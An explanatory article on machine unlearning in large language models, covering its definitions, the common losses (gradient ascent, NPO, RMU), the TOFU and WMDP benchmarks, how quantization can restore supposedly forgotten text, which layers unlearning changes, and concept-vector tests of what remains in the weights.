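# What Unlearning Changes Inside a Language Model

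## How a language model holds a fact, and what unlearning is supposed to do to it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. The term dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang imagined systems that could forget chosen data quickly and completely. Most of the early work responded to data-protection law (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand that their personal data be deleted, and they may do so after a company has trained a model on it. For large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, the material to be forgotten now also includes copyrighted novels and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

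The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model should stay the same. One sure way to unlearn the forget set is to train a new model in the same way on the retain set alone. This never-taught model (also called the "retrained model" or "oracle") is the standard, and methods that take less compute approximate it.

Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data, so one recipe yields a slightly different model on every run. A careful definition therefore compares distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, put it as follows. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R$ what is left of $D$ without $F$. Write $\Theta_R$ for a model trained on $R$ and $\Theta'$ for the unlearned model. Exact unlearning requires the two to have the same distribution, $P(\Theta') = P(\Theta_R)$. Approximate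 unlearning allows a gap up to some tolerance $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(P(\Theta'),\,P(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

The distance may compare weights or behaviour.

On this definition, an unlearned model may still answer forget-set questions correctly. A model trained without one encyclopedia article on Napoleon will still date Waterloo to 1815, since thousands of other texts give that date. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that unlearning has to remove only the additional knowledge that exists because of training on the forget set, so a model that refuses every question about Napoleon has gone further than it should.

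Retraining takes too much computation to be practical. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that Meta's Llama-2-7b took more than 184,000 hours of processor time to train, and that making it stop recalling the Harry Potter books took about one. Methods with mathematical guarantees exist for smaller models, but they need the second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of weights, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls intractable for language models. For a model with seven billion weights, the table of derivatives would have roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Nearly everyone therefore fine-tunes, which means training the original model a little further, with no guarantee about the resulting model.

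### One fact on its way through the network

Llama-2-7b completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger". It assigns almost all of its probability for the word after "are" to one of the two first names.

A transformer, the network design behind most language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each token separately and supplies much of the stored factual knowledge. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. The hidden state of a token after layer $\ell$ is therefore

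$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + M^{\ell}$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention and $M^{\ell}$ that of the MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the sum by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and rescales the resulting scores into probabilities.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, took the MLP term apart. Its first weight matrix consists of key vectors $k_i$, each of which responds to some pattern in the incoming hidden state $h$. Its second matrix consists of value vectors $v_i$, one for each key. The output is a weighted sum:

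$$M^{\ell} = \sum_i m_i^{\ell}\, v_i^{\ell}, \qquad m_i^{\ell} = f\big(k_i^{\ell} \cdot h\big)$$

The coefficient $m_i$ sets how strongly value vector $v_i$ is switched on, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The value vectors stay the same for every prompt, while the coefficients change with every token. Llama models have three MLP matrices, where older designs have two. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) treats the first two of the three together as the keys, so the same formula still applies.

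Multiplying a value vector by the output matrix produces a ranking of words. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one value vector ranks "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for such patterns in the 30 highest-ranked words of each of 120 value vectors sampled from GPT-2. The students connected 37% of the words to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. The researchers thought 37% was an underestimate because people find the task hard. The result is evidence for concept vectors, which are value vectors that promote words belonging to one recognisable concept, though the students found no pattern for most of the words.

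*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two models recall simple facts, such as which company owns Beats Music. Its account can be applied to the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are". In the early layers, MLPs add associations such as wizard, school, Ron and Hermione to the representation of "Potter", the last token of the name. Attention then carries the general meaning of "two best friends are" to the final token, where the model predicts the next word. In later layers, attention at that final token retrieves the associations from "Potter" that fit the question, and the output matrix turns the result into "Ron".

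When the researchers blocked attention from the final token to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, in somewhat lower layers, lowered it by 35 to 45%. Attention retrieved the answer in about 70% of the predictions, so this is the usual route but not the only one. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads, the parallel units inside attention, that derive an answer from the relation and hardly depend on the subject. For a question about a capital, such a head would make the names of many capitals more likely at once. A recalled fact is therefore the sum of several contributions, and cancelling one may be enough to change the answer.

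Hong and colleagues distinguish three ways fine-tuning can interfere with this process. It can change the value vectors, the coefficients or attention. Only a change to the value vectors alters what the MLPs store. If fine-tuning changes the coefficients or attention instead, the names of Harry's friends may still be in the weights even though the model no longer retrieves them.

### Four losses

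In most studies, an unlearning method is a loss function, a number that training reduces by adjusting the weights. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe its common form as a forget term plus a retain term, sometimes with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Four such losses appear often. In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the original model, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

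Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the exact words in the forget set, which has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show that even after the model has stopped producing an answer, each further step can change the output about as much as the last one did, and the model soon writes gibberish. Eldan and Russinovich had already noticed a different problem, which is that most words in a novel have little to do with that novel in particular. Penalizing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" therefore weakens the model's understanding of "my name is".

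Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_R\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

This method trains on the forget set in the same way, but also trains the model to keep the probability of the retain set's words from falling. These two goals can conflict. In the tests in *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that the model first forgot but lost much of its general performance, then regained performance as the forgetting faded.

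Negative preference optimisation (NPO) borrows from the techniques that train chat models on human preferences, and keeps only the dispreferred examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

NPO also lowers the probability of the forget set's words, but it measures that probability relative to the original model, and its loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of GA multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The factor is 1 at the start of training. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once an answer has become a hundred times less likely, so NPO has almost stopped pushing the probability down. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes GA. Zhang and colleagues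 prove, in a simplified setting, that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly with NPO than with GA.

Representation misdirection (RMU) leaves the output words alone and works on the hidden state $h_\theta$ at a chosen layer. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) writes the loss out in full:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_F\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2$$

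Here $u$ is a random vector of length one, and $c$ sets how far along $u$ the target lies. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies that the entries of $u$ are drawn between 0 and 1 before scaling. The first term pushes the hidden states of forget-set tokens towards this target. The second keeps the hidden states of retain-set tokens where the original model had them, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. For forget-set tokens, the later layers then receive an input that carries little meaning, though the formula includes no correct or incorrect answers.

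The never-taught model doesn't appear in any of the four losses either. Each loss specifies something easier to compute, in the hope that a model that satisfies it will resemble one that was never trained on the data.

### TOFU and WMDP

That hope is easiest to check on facts that exist nowhere else. For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned existing models on all of them, which raised the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98 out of 1. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the models learned these facts in a short round of fine-tuning, researchers can produce a model that was never taught them by repeating that round without those authors.

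The benchmark's main score compares the unlearned model with the never-taught one. For each question about a forgotten author, the average probability of several false answers is divided by the probability of a paraphrased true answer. These ratios should have similar distributions in the two models. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the distributions and gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the distributions were the same. If that probability is above 0.05, the test cannot distinguish them at the usual standard.

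None of the four methods in the original study, which included GA and GradDiff, reached 0.05 when forgetting just two authors. On the larger forget sets, some reached it by making the model unusable. Asked about an invented author's next plans, one model wrote of a series "behind running running running". Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported reasonable results with NPO-based methods, even when forgetting half of the TOFU data. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) described TOFU as the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning.

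The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a proxy test for dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them to cover material closely related to dangerous knowledge without containing it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. An unlearned model should score close to that while keeping its scores on other tests.

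Nobody can list the training documents that taught a model virology, so the forget set is a substitute assembled from scientific papers and code repositories, and there is no model that was never taught the material to compare against. Li and colleagues tested CUT, a close relative of RMU that steers hidden states along directions computed from pairs of "novice" and "expert" prompts instead of random directions. CUT lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions, and from 58.5% to only 57.0% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. But scores on MMLU's virology and computer-security questions fell steeply, so the model lost introductory material along with the hazardous kind.

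### What deserves the name

A method can do well on WMDP without producing a model that resembles one trained without the target data, and Yoon and colleagues think such a method should not be called unlearning. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified set of training data, judged against a model never trained on that data or the best available substitute. Much of the literature would then need other labels. They classify GA and NPO as suppression of output likelihood, RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, and Eldan and Russinovich's method as knowledge editing. They consider WMDP a measure of capability suppression. TOFU fits their definition, but several later papers that use it omit the comparison with the never-trained model and measure only how rarely the right answer appears, so a model that refused every question would get the top score.

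Their most persuasive example is about skills. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must later make the model unlearn them. A model that refuses to reproduce those solutions passes an output test but keeps whatever general ability it gained from them. If a model never trained on the traces would lack that ability, the unlearned model must lose it too.

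Triantafillou and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but swap the terms. They use "untraining" for deleting the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. They judge unlearning against a model trained without any example of the concept. The two goals can call for opposite actions. If the forget set holds only examples that the model would have got right without seeing them, untraining changes nothing, while unlearning the concept requires a large change. They cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted data, in which methods that worked when the forget set held every corrupted example failed badly when it held only some.

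There is a decent case for using "unlearning" loosely, and Yoon and colleagues make much of it themselves. In many deployments the danger is exposure, so it is enough for a model to reliably withhold the content. Methods for this need no access to the training data. Almost no one has the resources to train a version of a frontier model that never saw the content, so the strict definition is hard to test where it matters most. Xu and colleagues add that real requests often name a fact or a capability whose source records nobody can identify. One compromise is to keep "unlearning" as the general term and add qualifiers. Yoon and colleagues would accept this if each qualifier came with a stated guarantee, but Triantafillou and colleagues object that "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" leave it unclear whether the label describes the procedure or its result.

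The difference in evidence matters more than the choice of word. Researchers can ask whether a model still encodes a fact about an invented author or about virology, and they apply the same losses to both. But they can tell how much of the fact should remain only when they have a model that was never taught it for comparison.

### Removal, suppression, collapse

After Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b finishes the sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon". This answer is compatible with three explanations. In removal, the weights no longer connect Harry with Ron and Hermione, and the model fills the gap with stock fantasy. In suppression, the early layers still collect the two names at "Potter", but the readout, the later steps that turn encoded knowledge into words, now steers the output away from them. In collapse, the damage is general,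 and the model would get any character's friends wrong.

Collapse is the easiest of the three possibilities to check, by asking the model about other subjects. Eldan and Russinovich ran seven standard benchmarks and found small changes, such as a fall from 0.577 to 0.560 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, so general collapse is unlikely. More wrong answers about Hogwarts would not help us choose between the other two possibilities, since we would expect them in either case. Maini and colleagues report that other researchers soon found the method had not removed the books completely.

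Researchers usually look at hidden states to tell whether a fact has been removed or only suppressed. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from these states, such as which of four answers is correct. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, tested them on the other half at every layer of the CUT models, and found accuracy little better than chance. They concluded that the method had done more than mask the knowledge, but later studies have repeatedly found suppression where papers had reported removal. A failed probe does not prove removal, because the fact may be encoded in a form that no linear classifier picks up. Even when a probe succeeds, showing that the information is present, the model may not use it.

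The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, and lists the words that the state already favours. If "Ron" ranks high at a middle layer but has disappeared from the list by the last, something in between suppressed it. The method assumes that middle layers represent words in the same way as the final layer, and unlearning can change that representation. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, found knowledge that such changes had hidden from tools that, like the logit lens, only observe hidden states.

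Activation patching changes a model's internal values instead of only observing them. In its older form, researchers copy values from one run of a model into a run on a different input and see whether the output changes. Lee and colleagues copy between models on the same input. They replace the original model's hidden states at one layer with the unlearned model's and let the original model finish the computation. The original model's later layers can still read out the fact, so if the right answer comes out, the unlearned model's hidden states must have carried it. To see what full removal would look like, they repeat the procedure with hidden states from a model that was never taught the fact and compare how much the right answer's probability drops in each case. Such a model is easy to make for TOFU, but nobody has one for WMDP.

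## How much the weights change, and in which layers

An unlearned model differs from the original only in its weights, so anyone who has both models can subtract one set of weights from the other. Write $W_\ell$ for a weight matrix in layer $\ell$ of the original model and $W'_\ell$ for the same matrix after unlearning. The usual measure of the change is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the norm of the original matrix gives the relative size of the change:

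$$\Delta W_\ell = W'_\ell - W_\ell, \qquad r_\ell = \frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F}{\|W_\ell\|_F}$$

If every weight in a matrix has size 0.05 and moves by 0.0001, $r_\ell$ is 0.2%.

Unlearning can change a model's weights very little. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B before and after GradDiff made it forget a set of BBC news articles. The weights moved by 0.00003 on average and by 0.0165 at most, and 83% of them were identical to the last bit. The other 17% therefore moved by about 0.00017 on average. The number format may explain many of the exact matches. Training used bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so it can't record a much smaller change to a weight of that size.

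### Why the changes are small

Unlearning changes the weights little partly because it uses a low learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the rates in common use. MUSE, a benchmark built on BBC articles and the Harry Potter books, uses $10^{-5}$, and TOFU uses $10^{-5}$ or less. Meta trained Llama-3-8B at a peak rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, thirty times the MUSE rate. The usual optimiser moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, so at $10^{-5}$ a weight needs about ten steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001.

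The retain term also limits how much the weights change. GradDiff trains on the retain set, while other methods use a KL penalty that grows as the model's next-word probabilities on that set drift from the original model's. A large change to a weight tends to disturb these predictions, and the retain term then pushes the weight back, although neither version measures distance in weights directly. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues on the Harry Potter books, the retain term counted 2 to 300 times as much as the forget term, depending on the method.

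### Rounding to 4 bits

Developers often shrink a finished model by quantization, which means storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The procedure takes a block of weights, lays an evenly spaced grid over their range and rounds each weight to the nearest grid point. With $N$ bits, the distance between grid points is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

A block whose largest weight is 0.16 has steps of 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.00125 at 8 bits.

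Suppose unlearning has moved every weight in this block by 0.0001. A weight now rounds to a different grid point only if it started within 0.0001 of a rounding boundary and moved towards it. The boundaries are 0.02 apart, so if the weights are evenly spread, 0.0001/0.02, or 0.5%, of them cross one. The other 99.5% round to the same values as in the original model. At 8 bits, 8% of the weights cross a boundary.

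In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that forgotten text could return after this kind of rounding. They gave each model the opening words of passages from the Harry Potter books and scored, from 0 to 100, how closely its continuation matched the real one. They also asked questions about the retain set, which was made up of fan-wiki pages about the same books.

| Model | Recall of the books, full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Retained knowledge, full precision | 4 bits |
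|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Never-taught | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| GA with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

Across the methods with a retain term, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Two more careful rounding procedures, GPTQ and AWQ, gave nearly the same results on the news articles.

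Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, and it did not raise the never-taught model's score. The unlearned weights must therefore still have contained enough to reproduce much of the books, which is strong evidence that unlearning had not removed that information. It is weaker evidence about how the full-precision models kept the text out of their output. The last two columns show that rounding also undid collateral damage, so the models had moved back towards the original in general. On retained knowledge, GA with a KL penalty rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the rounded original's 50.5.

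Two of the study's other results are weaker evidence. Rounding the weights raised RMU's recall from 14.2 to 50.5, but this RMU model had scored zero on retained knowledge before rounding, so it had already collapsed. On RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people, rounding raised fill-in-the-blank accuracy from 46.1 to 64.6 after GA (the original model scored 85.9), but only from 46.2 to 48.9 after NPO.

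Mishra and Mehreen later counted how many weights rounded to the same value in their two models. With a separate grid for each matrix, the share was 83.4% at 16 bits, 99.0% at 8 bits and 99.94% at 4 bits. With a single grid for the whole model, it was 100.00% at 4 bits, where a few extreme weights widened the steps to 0.268. Practical quantizers use finer grids on small blocks, so fewer weights would match in a model compressed for use.

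### Attempts at a repair

To make the changes more likely to survive quantization to 4 bits, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to $10^{-4}$ and updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. For GA with a KL penalty, the 4-bit model's recall of the books fell from 75.6 to 16.4, but its retained knowledge also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With GradDiff, the same method lowered the full-precision model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 35.1 to 0.2.

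QUAIL uses a less direct method, adding a penalty whenever the model's raw output scores on forget-set text differ from the original model's by less than 0.5. On the news articles, recall after 4-bit rounding was 24.4 with plain GradDiff and between 24.2 and 37.0 with the different settings of QUAIL, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that forgetting survives rounding. This is probably because thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a difference of 0.5 in the output even when each is too small to survive rounding.

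In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product is added to a weight matrix. Adapters tolerate learning rates of $10^{-4}$ and above, so their changes to the weights can be larger. After NPO with a KL penalty, recall of the books was 16.8 before 4-bit rounding and 17.0 after.

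The same study also reran ordinary fine-tuning and did not reproduce the 2024 effect. Rounding to 4 bits raised no score for recall or knowledge of the forget set by more than 1.4 points. Several of these models had forgotten little, so rounding had little to restore. But GradDiff had reduced recall of the books to zero, and it stayed at zero after rounding. Recovery through rounding therefore depends on the training settings, and the 83% figure does not apply to every use of GA or NPO.

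Newer methods also hold up better when the weights are rounded. *KUDA* (2026), which works on hidden states as RMU does, found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though performance dropped somewhat at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports 4-bit recall of 5.8 on the news articles and 0.9 on the books, well below the 20.1 and 14.0 that the never-taught models scored after the same rounding.

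### Why size does not give the effect

In the worked example, one weight in 200 crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by a full step of 0.02, so the average change is still 0.0001. Rounding has turned a small shift in every weight into a large shift in a few. A 99.5% match between two rounded models therefore does not by itself prove that the unlearning is gone.

Rounding also moves nearly every weight, by up to 0.01, a hundred times as far as unlearning did in the example. Yet rounding to 4 bits lowered the original model's recall of the books only from 99.8 to 85.3, while the much smaller changes from GA with a KL penalty lowered it to 13.0.

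The effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose a row of 4,096 weights multiplies 4,096 inputs of magnitude 1, and every weight changes by 0.0001. If the signs of the changes match the signs of the inputs, the output shifts by 0.41. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is 0.0064. Both changes have the same Frobenius norm, but the first has 64 times the effect. Gradient training tends to produce changes that add up, while rounding errors mostly cancel.

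Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, express the general point with a standard approximation. For a small change $\Delta W$ to a model's weights $W$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(W + \Delta W) \approx \mathcal{L}(W) + g^{\top}\Delta W + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta W^{\top} H\, \Delta W$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The same $\Delta W$ may barely change the loss where it is flat but change it a great deal where it is steep or sharply curved.

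On this account, forgetting fails under rounding because training leaves the model in a narrow region of low forget loss, and rounding pushes it out. Wang and colleagues plotted the losses around a model that had unlearned the news articles, and the forget loss curved much more sharply than the retain loss. The plot covers only two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions, so the results of their fix are better evidence for this explanation. During training, they simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights, about 0.1% of the total, to steer the model towards a flatter region. For GA with a KL penalty, this alone cut recall of the books at 4 bits from 75.6 to 6.2, although retained knowledge fell from 51.3 to 32.2.

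Both explanations can be true. Small changes leave most of the original weights almost intact, and sharp curvature makes the forgetting fragile. The size of a change may help predict how well the forgetting withstands later training, but it cannot show what the change did.

### Which layers move

The few published layer profiles suggest that the changes are largest near the output. In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined a task vector, which is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on some data. Subtracting the forget set's task vector is a quick way to unlearn that data. They compared attention matrices from the first two, two middle and last two layers of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, and found larger changes in later layers. Because subtraction reverses the changes made by learning 1%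 of TOFU, this profile may differ from what GA or NPO would produce.

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, measured trained unlearning in three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They used adapters, and computed the change in each layer as

$$\Delta W_\ell = \|B_\ell A_\ell\|_F \cdot \frac{\alpha}{r}$$

where $r$ is the adapter's rank and $\alpha$ a fixed scaling constant, and they summed over the adapters in the layer. Layers 24 to 31, the last quarter of the language model, received disproportionately large updates in all three models. The formula does not divide by the size of the original weights. The loss also combined gradient ascent on harmful answers with training towards a refusal, so some of the late change may come from learning to refuse.

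RMU changes the layers in a very different pattern, because its designers chose in advance which ones to train. A common choice is layers 5, 6 and 7, which *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) used in its RMU runs. In the WMDP experiments of *Beyond Forgetting*, on models with 32 layers, the loss uses the hidden state at layer 7, and training updates only the second MLP matrix, which holds the value vectors, in layers 5, 6 and 7. In a 7-billion-parameter model such as Zephyr, these three matrices contain about 2.4% of the weights. Even if RMU trained the whole network, the layers after layer 7 could not change, because they don't affect the hidden state used in the loss.

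The layer that changes most is not necessarily the best place to intervene. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found high gradients in the final layers, but updating only the last two gave poor unlearning. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) updated different groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B to reduce toxic output. Changing one or two layers had little effect. Larger groups did better on average, but the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number, and middle and late layers were the most useful. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) tested six layers of gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, suppressing selected features of the hidden state at one layer at a time. The earliest, layer 3, gave the largest drop in hazardous cybersecurity knowledge.

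The effect of unlearning can depend heavily on which layer is edited. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) applied a variant of RMU to Zephyr at one layer after another, editing three matrices of the same shape each time. The original model scored 63.7% on the WMDP biology questions. Steering at layer 6 lowered this to 28.1%, close to guessing, but steering at layer 7 left it at 62.6%. Steering at layer 9 had no effect, while steering at layer 10 lowered the score to 29.6%. The retain texts in this test overlapped heavily with the forget texts, which makes unlearning harder and may explain some of this variation.

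Balaji and colleagues found that unlearning from text and unlearning from images changed similar layers, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71 between the two layer profiles. But unlearning from text also stopped nearly all harmful answers to image prompts, while LLaVA still failed to refuse 40% of harmful text prompts after unlearning from images. They concluded that the location of the weight changes could not explain this difference. A correlation of 0.55 allows some differences in location, but the result could not have been predicted from the norms alone.

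### Three meanings of "shallow"

Papers on unlearning use "shallow" to mean that the weights change little, that the edited layers are early in the network, or that only the output is affected. A method can be shallow in one sense and not in another. RMU edits early layers, but it changes the hidden states that every later layer receives, so it affects more than the output. The adapters in the vision-language models made their largest changes in late layers, at a learning rate thirty times that of MUSE. Balaji and colleagues nevertheless call the result shallow, because hidden states stayed almost the same until the final layers and harmful answers returned when the request was given as an image of text. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found a similar divergence in late layers in a text-only setting. GradDiff on the news articles was shallow in that it changed the weights little,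 but those changes reached every layer.

Only the effect on a layer's output bears directly on whether the model still encodes what it was supposed to forget. If unlearning changed nothing before layer 24, the hidden states up to that point would be the same as the original model's for any given prompt. They would still encode all the same facts, however much the later layers changed.

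## Traces of a concept that remain in the MLP weights

Researchers can sometimes tell what a value vector stores from the words it ranks highest, without giving the model a prompt. If "wand", "Hog" and "Herm" rank near the top, researchers can check whether those words still rank there after unlearning. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, ConceptVectors, around this check in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. It covers 285 concept vectors, 105 in LLaMA2-7B-chat and 180 in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team found that existing unlearning methods hardly alter these vectors. The detailed figures below come from the 2024 preprint, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*.

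### Finding a concept vector

Each of the two models has 32 layers with 11,008 value vectors per layer, or 352,256 candidates. The researchers multiplied every candidate by the output matrix to score each word. They sorted the vectors in each layer by average score and used this order to drop 30% of them. For each of the rest, about 247,000 per model, they gave GPT-4 the 200 highest-scoring words and asked it to rate, from 0 to 1, how clearly the words related to one specialised topic. They looked through the vectors rated above 0.85 and kept those with a concrete, specific concept. Vectors in early layers tended to be general (Italian culture) or grammatical (plural verbs), so the benchmark uses only middle and upper layers.

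A typical example is vector 10,513 in layer 20 of LLaMA2-7B-chat, which represents Harry Potter. Its top tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row", "Vol", "Ministry", "Sort", "Herm" and "wand", many of which are word fragments. Other vectors represent Netflix, the Olympic Games and heroin.

A clear word list doesn't prove that the model uses the vector much. To test this, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry of that vector only. They then asked the altered model ten questions about the concept, written by GPT-4, and questions about five other concepts. They compared each answer with the original model's answer using BLEU, which measures overlap in short sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 1. A vector stayed in the benchmark only if the scores for its own concept and the other concepts differed by more than 0.2. This test excluded 19% of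 130 candidates in LLaMA2-7B-chat and 27% of 245 in OLMo-7B.

### The vectors after unlearning

The benchmark compares each concept vector before and after unlearning. Cosine similarity measures whether the vector still points the same way (1 means exactly the same direction), and Jaccard similarity measures how far the two lists of 200 top words overlap. If $k$ words have dropped out of the list and $k$ others have taken their places, the two lists share $200-k$ words and contain $200+k$ different words between them:

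$$J = \frac{200-k}{200+k}$$

A Jaccard similarity of 0.98 therefore means that about 2 of the 200 words are new, and 0.725 means about 32.

The fine-tuning methods trained the model on Wikipedia text about the concept or on its own continuations of such text. One of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to prefer one response to another, and here the preferred response was text about a different concept. MEMIT edits individual facts. It takes a statement such as "the author of Harry Potter is J.K. Rowling" and changes the value vectors of a few layers so that the model completes it differently. One version replaces the answer with a meaningless dummy. The other, "max entropy", spreads the model's predictions over many words so that the answer no longer stands out.

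Hong, Yu and colleagues added Needle as a reference point. This method is given the location of the concept vector, applies the same noise as the validation test, and then runs gradient ascent on that single vector. The table shows results for LLaMA2-7B-chat, with the number of new words calculated from the Jaccard similarity.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Jaccard similarity | New words in the top 200 | BLEU, questions on the concept | BLEU, other concepts |
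|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.999 | 0.988 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| GA with KL penalty | 0.999 | 0.988 | 1 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.999 | 0.983 | 2 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 0.985 | 2 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.999 | 0.980 | 2 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| The same, value vectors only | 0.999 | 0.983 | 2 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT, dummy answer | 0.924 | 0.725 | 32 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
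| MEMIT, max entropy | 0.964 | 0.813 | 21 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.179 | 0.022 | 191 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

In OLMo-7B, fine-tuning replaced slightly more words, three or four out of 200. MEMIT replaced 25 to 51, and Needle nearly all of them.

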